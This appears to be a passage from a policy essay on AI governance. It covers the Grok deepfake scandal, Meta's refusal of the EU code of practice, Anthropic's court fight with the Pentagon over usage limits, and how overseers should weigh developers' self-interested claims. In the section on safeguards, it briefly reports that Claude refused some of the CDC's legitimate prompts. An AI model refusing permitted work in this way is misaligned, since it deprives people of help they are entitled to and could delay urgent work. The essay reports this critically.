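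Developers also influence how much a regulator knows, and a firm that withholds information is badly placed to complain that the regulator knows too little. In February 2026 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, demanded detailed content moderation data from Meta, TikTok and X. The companies challenged the demands and lost on 30 October, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*. X had said that complying would cost it millions of pounds. The Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026) explains that the court wanted evidence of the burden the demands added to the companies' existing duties, and found none. The case concerned social media posts, not AI models.

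The philosopher David Estlund argues that expertise alone does not give someone the right to rule, and he calls the mistake of thinking it does the expert/boss fallacy. In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he imagines replying to someone who claims to know best, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" People can reasonably disagree about who the experts are, and he thinks political power needs a justification that every reasonable point of view can accept. An expert's claim to rule usually fails that test. Estlund thinks a democratic procedure can pass it, partly because it tends to make better decisions than choosing at random.

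A developer that releases a dangerous model gives outsiders no orders, but it decides what risks they face, and they can't opt out. Estlund's question therefore applies to it with nearly the same force. The developer might answer that it only wants to run its own business and isn't trying to be anyone's boss. That would be a good answer if its product could hurt only its buyers.

Estlund's question applies to regulators too. Expertise alone does not give an agency's experts the right to give orders; they need a law that gives them the power. Raz gives a good reason to doubt the authority of a hopelessly incompetent agency, and such an agency would be a problem for Estlund as well, since his defence of democracy depends partly on how well it decides. But if the agency loses its claim to decide, the claim does not pass to the developer, who still has to explain why outsiders should accept its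 judgement about risks to them.

### Meta declines the European code

In July 2025 Meta insisted on deciding for itself how to comply with the EU's AI Act. It declined to sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's rules. Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, according to Reuters (2025), and signatories' commitments include a policy for complying with copyright law. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the decision on 18 July, two weeks before the rules began to apply.

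Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He objected that the EU's AI Code of Practice created legal uncertainty for developers and went further than the AI Act. He also said that it could slow AI progress in Europe and hurt European companies (The Decoder, *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*).

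Most of Meta's main competitors signed the code. OpenAI and Mistral, a French developer, had already said that they would, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025), and Music Business Worldwide's *Meta rejects EU’s AI Code of Practice* (2025) adds Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed too, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Mistral signed even though it had recently joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to the AI Act, a request the Commission declined.

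These signatures are some evidence that developers could accept the code, though the signatories had their own motives; OpenAI, for example, wanted to expand in Europe. Meta also had a motive for refusing to sign, since the code has a chapter on copyright and authors were suing Meta over the books it had used for training. The signatures and motives don't show whether the code went beyond the Act, but a lawyer could check that by comparing the two texts. Kaplan's prediction about European progress is much harder to check, because we can't observe how Europe would have progressed without the code.

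Meta remained bound by the Act despite its decision. The duties for general-purpose models applied to it from 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. No fine or restriction on Meta's models under these rules is publicly known. Meta has chosen how to comply, but the Commission can still decide whether its approach is adequate. Even people who favour outside control could accept this limited form of developer choice.

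### Grok and people who were not customers

Grok, xAI's chatbot, is a harder test of the view because many of the people it hurt had never chosen to use it. Reports of users getting Grok to undress women in photographs began in May 2025. By late December the practice had become a trend on X, Musk's social network, where Grok posted the results publicly. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) describes a study by the research group AI Forensics of posts from 25 December to 1 January. People in "minimal attire" appeared in 53% of the images. Of these, 81% showed people presenting as women, and 2% showed people who seemed to be 18 or younger. The ages are rough because an AI model estimated them. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more,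 citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

Regulators moved quickly at first. On 5 January Ofcom gave X until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users, and X met the deadline (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). That week the European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026 (The Decoder, *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*). On 9 January X stopped the Grok account from making images for users who didn't pay, but everyone could still make them with X's edit button or in the separate Grok app.

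Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so the next day. Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship. On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation, which could lead to fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. On 14 January California's attorney general opened another investigation, and X announced that Grok would no longer alter images of real people on the network to show them in revealing clothes. Later that month, reporters found that some users could still get such images. The Philippines blocked Grok on 16 January and restored it five days later, after xAI promised to remove certain tools. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, after X added safeguards, and Indonesia lifted its block on 1 February.

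The formal investigations have taken much longer. The Commission opened one on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and Vergnolle was still awaiting its outcome on 3 December. The law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. She found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three reports, and in one had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok had broken privacy law. In October Ofcom said it had gathered its evidence but had not yet decided whether X had broken the law. It also said a gap in the Online Safety Act prevented it from investigating images people made in the standalone Grok app. The company, now called SpaceXAI, had nevertheless restricted the app after talks with Ofcom.

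Market pressure did little to protect the people in the photographs. Some of Grok's customers wanted the images, and the company's first restriction limited part of the feature to paying users. Payment may make an abuser easier to trace, but it also lets the company earn money from the abuse. A woman who disliked what Grok was doing could leave X, but anyone with her picture could still upload it.

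Lawsuits have been slow and unpleasant for the women who brought them. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January over sexualised images of her. The company then sued her in Texas, claiming that its terms of service barred her from suing in New York, and on 20 October a judge let its case continue (Clough, 2026, *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*). Other women have brought a proposed class action in California. xAI tried to make them reveal their names, but a judge found their fear of retaliation reasonable (Kim, 2026, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). In September the court also refused to pause their case or move it to Texas (Konnath, 2026, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). The women may still win, but no award of damages in these cases is known almost a year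 after the images appeared, and money won't remove copies that other people have saved.

The company also disputes who should pay. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reports that in July it sued a user over images he had made with Grok. Users who make such images deserve much of the blame, but few could compensate thousands of victims, and a developer that can make its users pay has less reason to build safeguards.

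Thierer could fairly reply that his position never required governments to tolerate this. The threat was concrete by early January, and he favours targeted laws against specific abuses. Minnesota passed such a law, banning sexually explicit AI deepfakes. Musk's company went to court to block it, with the US Justice Department's support, but a federal judge refused to do so on 4 September, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). A developer that opposes both advance permission and targeted laws leaves its victims with little besides ordinary lawsuits.

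Regulation has not worked well either. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that an EU ban on AI systems that make such images took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* (UA.News) reports a German think tank's finding that nine of the ten most popular "undressing" sites in the EU were still accessible that day. The quickest concessions came in January, when the company faced national blocks, official deadlines and bad publicity at once, so it is hard to say which of them worked. The blocks in Malaysia and the Philippines ended with promises or new safeguards within two weeks, but they also cut off everyone who was using Grok for something harmless.

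The victims in this dispute had some advantages as litigants, because many could see the image and Grok's public replies showed which model had made it. A hospital that loses its records to an attacker may never learn which model the attacker used, in which case it cannot tell which developer to sue.

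## The view that a developer may refuse a harmful or unlawful demand

People who hold the third view think a developer may sometimes refuse a demand, whoever makes it, because of what it would have to do to comply. In the same way, a bookkeeper who normally does what her manager says may still refuse to falsify the accounts.

A demand is unlawful if the overseer has no legal power to make it or if complying would require the developer to break the law. A developer that refuses such a demand can claim to be upholding the law, and a court can check that claim. A harmful demand may still be lawful, and if it is, a developer that refuses it can appeal only to its own moral judgement.

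People sometimes have to obey even an unlawful demand. In 1963 Martin Luther King and other civil rights leaders defied a court injunction by marching in Birmingham, Alabama. The US Supreme Court upheld their contempt convictions in *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), holding that they should have asked a court to lift the injunction before they broke it. Two years later the same court overturned a conviction from those marches under the city's parade ordinance because it found the ordinance unconstitutional. A developer that refuses a demand it thinks unlawful is therefore in a much weaker legal position if the demand is a judge's order than if it is an official's letter.

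### Rawls's conditions

The best-known account of justified law-breaking is in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) by the philosopher John Rawls. He defined civil disobedience as a public, non-violent, conscientious and political act against the law, usually aimed at changing a law or policy. People who commit it accept the legal consequences, which shows that they still respect the legal system. Rawls thought civil disobedience should respond to substantial and clear injustice, chiefly violations of basic liberties, after ordinary political appeals have failed. He also thought that there should not be so many groups disobeying at once that respect for the law collapses.

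These conditions rule out evasion. A developer that secretly leaves a compulsory filter switched off fails them, however good its reasons.

Rawls had a separate category, conscientious refusal, for people who decline to obey a more or less direct command, such as the pacifist who won't serve in the army. Such a person need not be trying to change the law and may act on religious or personal principles that most people don't share. A developer that turns down a demand is usually closer to the pacifist than to the marchers in Birmingham. But Rawls thought a state may override even a sincere refusal in order to protect other people's liberties.

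### Can a company act from conscience?

Rawls excluded disobedience that rests only on self-interest, which is an obvious problem for a company. Elizabeth Pollman, a scholar of company law, describes in *Corporate Disobedience* (2019) how firms break the law for many reasons, sometimes as part of an innovation and sometimes to try to change the rule. Uber, for example, launched in cities where its drivers lacked the licences that taxi drivers needed. Company law officially allows none of this. Companies may exist only for lawful purposes, and directors who knowingly make a company break the law breach their duty to it, even if doing so is profitable. Pollman thinks this strict rule overlooks how disobedience has contributed to legal change.

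A firm can easily refuse in public, but accepting the consequences is more complicated. A protester goes to jail herself, while a firm pays a fine with its shareholders' money and may have budgeted for it. If the fine is smaller than the profit from disobeying, paying it is very little evidence that the firm respects the law.

A developer that refuses a demand usually has mixed motives. In 2016 Apple refused to write software that would help the FBI get into a dead terrorist's iPhone, and publicly challenged the court order. The Justice Department replied that Apple was protecting its business model and its brand. Apple may well have been doing that while also sincerely believing that the software would endanger its customers. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so no appeal court decided who was right.

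Outsiders have to judge a company's conscience from its conduct. They can check whether it held its position before the position became useful to it, what it gave up, and whether it offered the other side a way out. A firm that passes these checks has done about as much as it can to show that it is acting on conscience. Its employees have consciences in the ordinary sense, and an engineer who thinks a project is wrong can refuse to work on it or resign without committing the whole company to the same position.

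### Loosening a safeguard and adding one

Supporters of the third view usually have in mind a demand to make a model less safe. There are good reasons to treat this differently from a demand to make it safer. A developer that obeys an order to hold a model back rarely becomes a party to wrongdoing, because it is mostly doing nothing, whereas a developer that lifts a limit on using its model for surveillance supplies the tool. For a similar reason, many countries let pacifists refuse to fight but don't exempt factory owners who object to safety inspections.

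Safeguards tend to reduce sales, so a developer that insists on keeping one is often acting against its own financial interest, which is some evidence of sincerity. If it is wrong to keep the safeguard, its customers lose a service they can often buy elsewhere, whereas if it wrongly refuses to add one, strangers may suffer harm that nobody can undo.

However, keeping a safeguard can also hurt people. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. But a filter that sensibly stops strangers from asking about dangerous germs could delay scientists in an outbreak, and a badly timed refusal in a war could lead to deaths.

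A government can also demand a harmful restriction, for example by ordering a developer to make its model refuse all questions about a minister's corruption. A developer that refused this order would have better grounds than many developers that refuse to remove a restriction. Companies can also call almost any restriction a safeguard, including a ban on using their models to build a rival product.

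Whether a developer may refuse a demand depends on whether complying would make it take part in harming others, how bad and how permanent the harm would be, and whether refusing would itself leave someone in danger. Whether the demand is for more caution or less is useful evidence but not decisive. A demand to loosen a safeguard will more often justify refusal on these grounds. A developer resisting a safety order has to show that the order itself would hurt people, not just reduce the developer's revenue.

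### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the main real case of a developer refusing to loosen its usage limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August, gives the most detailed account of it. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic let its military users do some things it forbids ordinary customers to do, including offensive cyber operations, but its terms for them always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

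Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits and couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude. Both limits were in force when the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and when, in July 2025, it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei thought that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

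On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Amodei published an essay that month calling for firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and discussed the subject with the New York Times in February. On 24 February he met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But Hegseth said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department, and he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept.

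If Anthropic did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. He might instead obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Lin pointed out that together the threats imply Anthropic is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

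The formal designation followed on 3 March. The only analysis behind it was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating the contract. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. On 4 March he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

Because the Pentagon had used two statutes, Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March. On 8 April the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, let the other designation stand while it considered the case. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing how the military gets its AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*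 (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on 3 June.

### Two rulings on the same events

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
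| Chance to respond beforehand | The Constitution required it | Urgency excused its absence |
| Steps the Pentagon skipped | Serious errors | Harmless errors |
| Milder measures | No sign that the Pentagon considered any | A clean break was reasonable |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

The courts disagreed about motive because the statutes are worded differently. In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic had trained Claude not to perform certain tasks, which counted as "manipulating" the product. The law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to a passage that The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes from Anthropic's petition for a rehearing. Lin read the narrower statute as covering covert acts such as sabotage. Anthropic had stated its terms openly,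 and she thought a supplier doesn't become an adversary by bargaining stubbornly.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington. The statute lists people who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product, and she argued that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts like the others. The National Law Review points out that the majority's broader reading would cover a software company able to cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether it would also cover a logistics firm that won't send staff into a war zone without protection. But Congress wrote "any person", and the majority could fairly say that a system can fail soldiers whatever its maker's motive.

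The courts disagreed about free speech for reasons other than the statutes. Lin relied heavily on Michael's memo, in which he complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also noted that nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply-chain concern while the negotiations were private. The majority in Washington found no causal link between Anthropic's speech and its exclusion. According to the National Law Review, the majority observed that the Pentagon had never retaliated during years of advocacy and had kept negotiating after Anthropic published articles calling for limits.

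Anthropic refused the contract term and criticised it in the same statement, so the timing doesn't settle the question. Hegseth's ultimatum two days earlier had made the designation depend on the contract, which supports the majority. The language of the memo and the announcements supports Lin. A plausible reading of all this evidence is that Anthropic would have lost its Pentagon work for the refusal alone, and that making the refusal public led to a harsher punishment.

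The courts also disagreed about whether an earlier hearing would have changed anything. Lin thought it could have, because Michael's memo contained a basic technical mistake that the company could have corrected before the designation. Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and the government no longer claims otherwise. The majority thought the Pentagon would have decided the same way, and accepted that the matter was urgent, since war with Iran began within days.

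The government's remaining technical argument was that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. The majority thought it enough that the company trains the model and could in theory supply updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests every new version and decides whether to install it. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether it could trust the company.

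In practice, the Pentagon can still exclude Claude. Lin's permanent injunction covers the designation under the narrower statute, but the other remains in force, according to the National Law Review. Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

### A supplier's veto or a seller's terms

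The government's best argument is that a supplier should not hold a veto over military operations. Unlike a president who fights a war badly or spies on voters, Amodei can't be voted out. Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and a company that forbids some of it substitutes its own judgement for theirs. Commanders also have to plan, and Joel Thayer (2026) stresses in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that operations become uncertain when the maker of a critical system reserves control over its lawful uses. He represents the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, and supported the Pentagon in the Washington case.

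The Pentagon's example came from Michael, who said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility. But the Pentagon had reason to dislike the arrangement even if Anthropic would always have said yes, because nobody would want to be waiting on the phone during a missile attack.

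Anthropic answers that a seller may decline terms. In 2016 the drug company Pfizer restricted the sale of several of its products to stop prisons from using them in executions. Executions were lawful in many American states, and Pfizer declined to supply the drugs but didn't claim a veto over capital punishment. The government may pursue a lawful use, but it doesn't follow that every company must help.

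A refusal amounts to a veto only if the customer cannot turn to another supplier. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Anthropic was withholding its own product, and it had offered to help the Pentagon switch.

The government's argument would be stronger if the customer had no substitute. If the few companies able to build frontier models all refused the same term, they would decide what the military could do with such models. The argument is also stronger against limits that a developer trains into the model. A general can break a contract term in an emergency and argue about it afterwards, but he can't override a model that won't do the task. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas's worry at the hearing in May that Claude "might not work in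 ways the government wants it to work". A developer that trains such limits into a model should at least tell the customer exactly what they are before the sale.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google, whose companies stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. It lists one brief supporting the Pentagon, Thayer's. This is evidence that many informed people accepted Anthropic's refusal, so it bears on legitimacy only in the descriptive sense.

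### A customer with a regulator's powers

The Pentagon was buying Claude, not regulating it, and didn't ask Anthropic to delay or withdraw a model. The two limits did not affect what the public could use. Anthropic broke no law by turning down a customer's terms, so it did not have to meet Rawls's conditions for breaking one. It would still have met several of them, because it refused openly, had held the same position for two years, and went to court instead of cutting off the service.

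Lin said repeatedly that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and Anthropic had to accept that. Under American law, the government has more freedom to react to speech as an employer or buyer than when it uses its sovereign power over everyone. But Lin held that it had gone well beyond a buyer's role when it banned Anthropic from the whole federal government and told contractors not to deal with the company even in private business. The government conceded that no statute let Hegseth give contractors that order.

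The designation that survived in Washington is narrower. It bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Most of that restriction is an ordinary choice for a buyer to make. The official finding that Anthropic threatens national security goes further than a buyer needs, although the majority thought that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have been just as damaging. The majority also noted reports that the company's valuation had risen above $900 billion since its exclusion. Anthropic had told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, so its refusal looked expensive at first, even if it turned out not to be.

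None of this helps a developer that wants to defy an order to hold back a model. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because a contract requires both parties' consent, but a regulator's order under a valid statute binds a developer without its consent. When the Commerce Department issued its order against Claude Fable 5 in June, while both lawsuits were pending, Anthropic could not respond by declining to sell.

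The Defense Production Act could also have turned the Pentagon's request into a command. If Hegseth had used it, Anthropic should first have asked a court whether the Act allowed such an order. If it had lost, its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons would have needed separate defences. The surveillance limit protects basic liberties, and Rawls thought violations of those could justify breaking the law. The weapons limit rested mainly on Anthropic's claim that Claude was too unreliable, which the Pentagon could have tested for itself. If Anthropic had still refused after losing in court, it would have been breaking the law, and on Rawls's account it would have had to do so openly and accept the penalty.

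## How much an interested developer's technical claim is worth

The Pentagon could have tested for itself whether Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, but overseers often can't test a developer's claims. If a developer tells them that a jailbreak is harmless or that a repair will take months, they have to decide how much to believe a firm that loses money while its model is off the market.

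### When an objection is evidence

The value of a firm's objection as evidence depends on how much more often the firm objects when the overseer is wrong than when the overseer is right. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. If the firm would object equally often in both cases, the overseer learns nothing from the objection.

Suppose 30 of every 100 orders are mistaken. A candid firm objects to 27 of the 30 mistaken orders (90%) and 14 of the 70 sound ones (20%). Since 27 of its 41 objections are right, an objection from this firm raises the chance that an order is mistaken from 30% to about 66%. A second firm objects to 95% of the mistaken orders and 90% of the sound ones. On average, 28.5 of its 91.5 objections are right, so its objection raises the chance only to about 31%.

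The second firm catches slightly more of the overseer's mistakes than the first, but its objections are nearly worthless because it also objects to almost every correct order. Its staff may sincerely think that nearly every order is wrong. Its silence is more useful, because the chance that an order is a mistake falls to about 18% if the firm accepts it without complaint.

These figures count an objection only as a yes or no, but developers also give reasons, and the overseer can check some of them. A reputation for habitual complaints should reduce the weight of a developer's word, but not the weight of a test that other people can repeat, such as one showing that an existing filter blocks the dangerous output.

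### What silence means

The economist Paul Milgrom explained in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) why people should be suspicious of a party that could prove its claim and doesn't. Imagine that every model has a safety score from 1 to 10, which the developer can publish or hide but cannot forge. A developer with a 10 will publish it. The overseer then knows that a hidden score is 9 at most, and might guess 5, the average of the remaining scores. A developer with a 9 therefore does better by publishing too. The same reasoning applies to an 8, then a 7, and so on, until only a developer with a 1 has nothing to gain from publishing.

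The result holds only if the overseer knows that the developer has the score and if the developer loses little by publishing it. The overseer also has to draw the right conclusion when the score is withheld, and people often don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, reports laboratory experiments in which people who received no information were not sceptical enough about what the other side was hiding.

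A developer may have decent reasons for keeping test results from the public, because publishing them could reveal a jailbreak to attackers or give away trade secrets. Those reasons are much weaker when the overseer offers to read the results in confidence. If the developer still refuses, the overseer can fairly assume the results are bad.

The same goes for governments. Officials who say they have seen a dangerous demonstration can usually show it to the developer, and if they won't, the developer may reasonably suspect that it was unimpressive. Officials who have to protect an intelligence source can still show the evidence to a judge with a security clearance, and a government that resists even that deserves the same suspicion as a developer that hides its logs.

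### Choosing between experts

Overseers and developers often each have experts who contradict the other side's. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson could reasonably choose between them. He lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- what people qualified to judge the experts think of them, including their formal credentials
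- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

A layperson usually can't tell whether a technical argument is correct, but can often tell whether the other side has answered it. If the developer rebuts every point the overseer makes and the overseer rebuts none of the developer's, that is some evidence that the developer knows more. Quick, polished answers are weaker evidence because, as Goldman points out, well-coached witnesses give them too. A company with a large communications department will nearly always sound better prepared than a small agency.

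Other experts' agreement with a claim is evidence for it only if they would have noticed a mistake. In the invented example, if a second candid firm examines the order independently and also objects, the chance that the order is mistaken rises from 66% to about 90%. If the second firm only repeats the first firm's objection, the chance stays at 66%. AI developers share a dislike of precedents that could later bind them, so a joint letter from five of them is much weaker evidence than five independent reviews. Support for the developer from a rival that would gain from the order is much better evidence.

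Credentials are a fairly weak guide to whose claims about frontier models to trust, since many of the people best able to judge a safety researcher work for one of the companies or used to. Interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of the gap may have arisen because companies pay for studies of drugs that already look promising, so it doesn't show that the company-funded researchers lied.

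Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of whether to trust them. In 2000, for example, only an expert could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right has earned some trust on questions that nobody else can check yet. Anyone can check a developer's promise of a working repair by Friday in the same way, but nobody can check its claim that a withheld model would have done no harm as long as the model stays withheld.

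Goldman assumes that laypeople don't have time to become experts before they must decide. An overseer can hire experts, so it should need these indirect methods less than a juror does.

### What rules were supposed to cost

Economists have compared predictions with results most thoroughly for the cost of environmental and workplace rules. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compares estimates made beforehand with later assessments of the actual cost for 28 rules, most of them from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The estimates of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

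In an earlier version covering 25 rules, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) generally counted an estimate as accurate if the actual cost came within 25% of it. They also found that some rules cost less than expected because they achieved less than expected, since a firm that ignores a rule spends nothing to comply with it. For each unit of pollution removed, EPA and OSHA overestimated the cost about as often as they underestimated it.

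All of these estimates came from the regulators. Harrington and colleagues left out industry's forecasts because firms might exaggerate, so their study can't show that firms do exaggerate, though people sometimes cite it as if it did.

Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, reviews several studies that did look at industry's forecasts:

- The consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett compared forecasts of capital spending for five EPA rules from the 1970s. Industry's were too high for four of the rules and EPA's for three.
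- Hart Hodges studied 12 environmental and workplace rules in 1997, mainly using industry's estimates. All 12 were too high, and 11 were more than double the later figure.
- Anderson and Sherwood compared predicted and actual price rises under EPA's rules for fuels and vehicles in 2002. Most predictions were too high, and EPA's tended to be closer than industry's.

Simpson warns against reading bias into such results. Because a few costs turn out far higher than expected, forecasts that are right on average can still be too high most of the time. In his simplest model, about 59% of such forecasts are too high. At that rate, the chance that all 12 of Hodges's forecasts would be too high is about 0.2%, so this effect alone is unlikely to explain his result. But Hodges's cases may be unusually striking, and Harrington and colleagues point out that he sometimes compared a forecast with a later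 forecast instead of with actual spending.

A forecast can also be honest and still far too high, because people adapt. When American officials set a limit for a toxic chemical in cattle, they relied on an estimate that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Farmers changed their practices, and only three cows had to be destroyed. A delay before a rule takes effect also gives people time to adapt. Companies spent the two years before the American rule on CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, looking hard for substitutes, and the phase-out ended up cheaper than first forecast. Harrington and colleagues suspect that some industry warnings would have been roughly right if the rule had taken effect at once. Likewise, a developer may honestly say a repair will take three months, but its engineers may find a shortcut two weeks later, so the overseer should ask again.

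### When industry was right

The oil industry had a financial interest when it challenged EPA's 2012 biofuel quota, and it was partly right. The quota made refiners blend in cellulosic biofuel, which comes from plant material such as stalks and wood chips. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion (2013), EPA had projected that producers would make 8.65 million gallons that year. They made about 22,000, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *DC Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on Biofuels Targets* (2013), and refiners had to buy credits to cover the shortfall.

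As farmdoc daily (2013) explains, the court accepted much of EPA's technical method but objected to the agency's admitted "tilt" towards high projections, which it had adopted to help the biofuel industry grow. The court threw out the projection because it "did not take neutral aim at accuracy", according to Justia's *American Petroleum Institute v. EPA* (2013). It rejected the oil industry's other objection, about a broader category of biofuels. The judges could reach both conclusions by reading EPA's own explanation of how it had made the projection, without having to trust the oil companies.

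Regulators have underestimated costs too. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, reports 34 comparisons of predictions with results and finds only a slight tendency to overestimate costs and benefits. In one case, the price of renewable fuel credits exceeded EPA's cost estimates by as much as 1,400% in 2013, although speculators probably caused some of the increase. According to Simpson's summary, the US Office of Management and Budget looked at 40 rules in 2005 and found that officials had overestimated the cost of 16, underestimated that of 12 and got 12 about right. An industry complaint that the official estimate was too low would therefore have been correct for 30% of these rules, which is too often to dismiss such complaints unread.

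Officials can also be too optimistic about engineering. OSHA expected lead smelters to adopt new technologies to clean the air in their plants. Years later those technologies had not progressed, the only American smelter using one had gone bankrupt, and plants mostly relied on respirators. A manufacturer who had told OSHA the technology wasn't ready would have been right.

### Claims about safety

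A developer that resists an order usually claims both that the order is expensive and that its model is safe enough. Studies of costs are little help in judging the safety claim. Tobacco is the worst precedent. After research linked smoking to cancer in the early 1950s, the main American cigarette companies jointly promised in a 1954 advertisement to support research into smoking and health. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) how the industry then spent decades funding scientists and publicity to make the danger look unsettled. An executive at one company wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product." In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the companies had deceived the public about the dangers of smoking for about 50 years.

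The companies were going to dispute the evidence whatever it showed, so their objections were like those of the second firm in the invented example, but worse. Some of the scientists they funded had excellent credentials and did sound work on other causes of disease, which made it harder for the public to see the campaign's purpose. Much of what people now know about the campaign comes from internal documents that came out through leaks and lawsuits.

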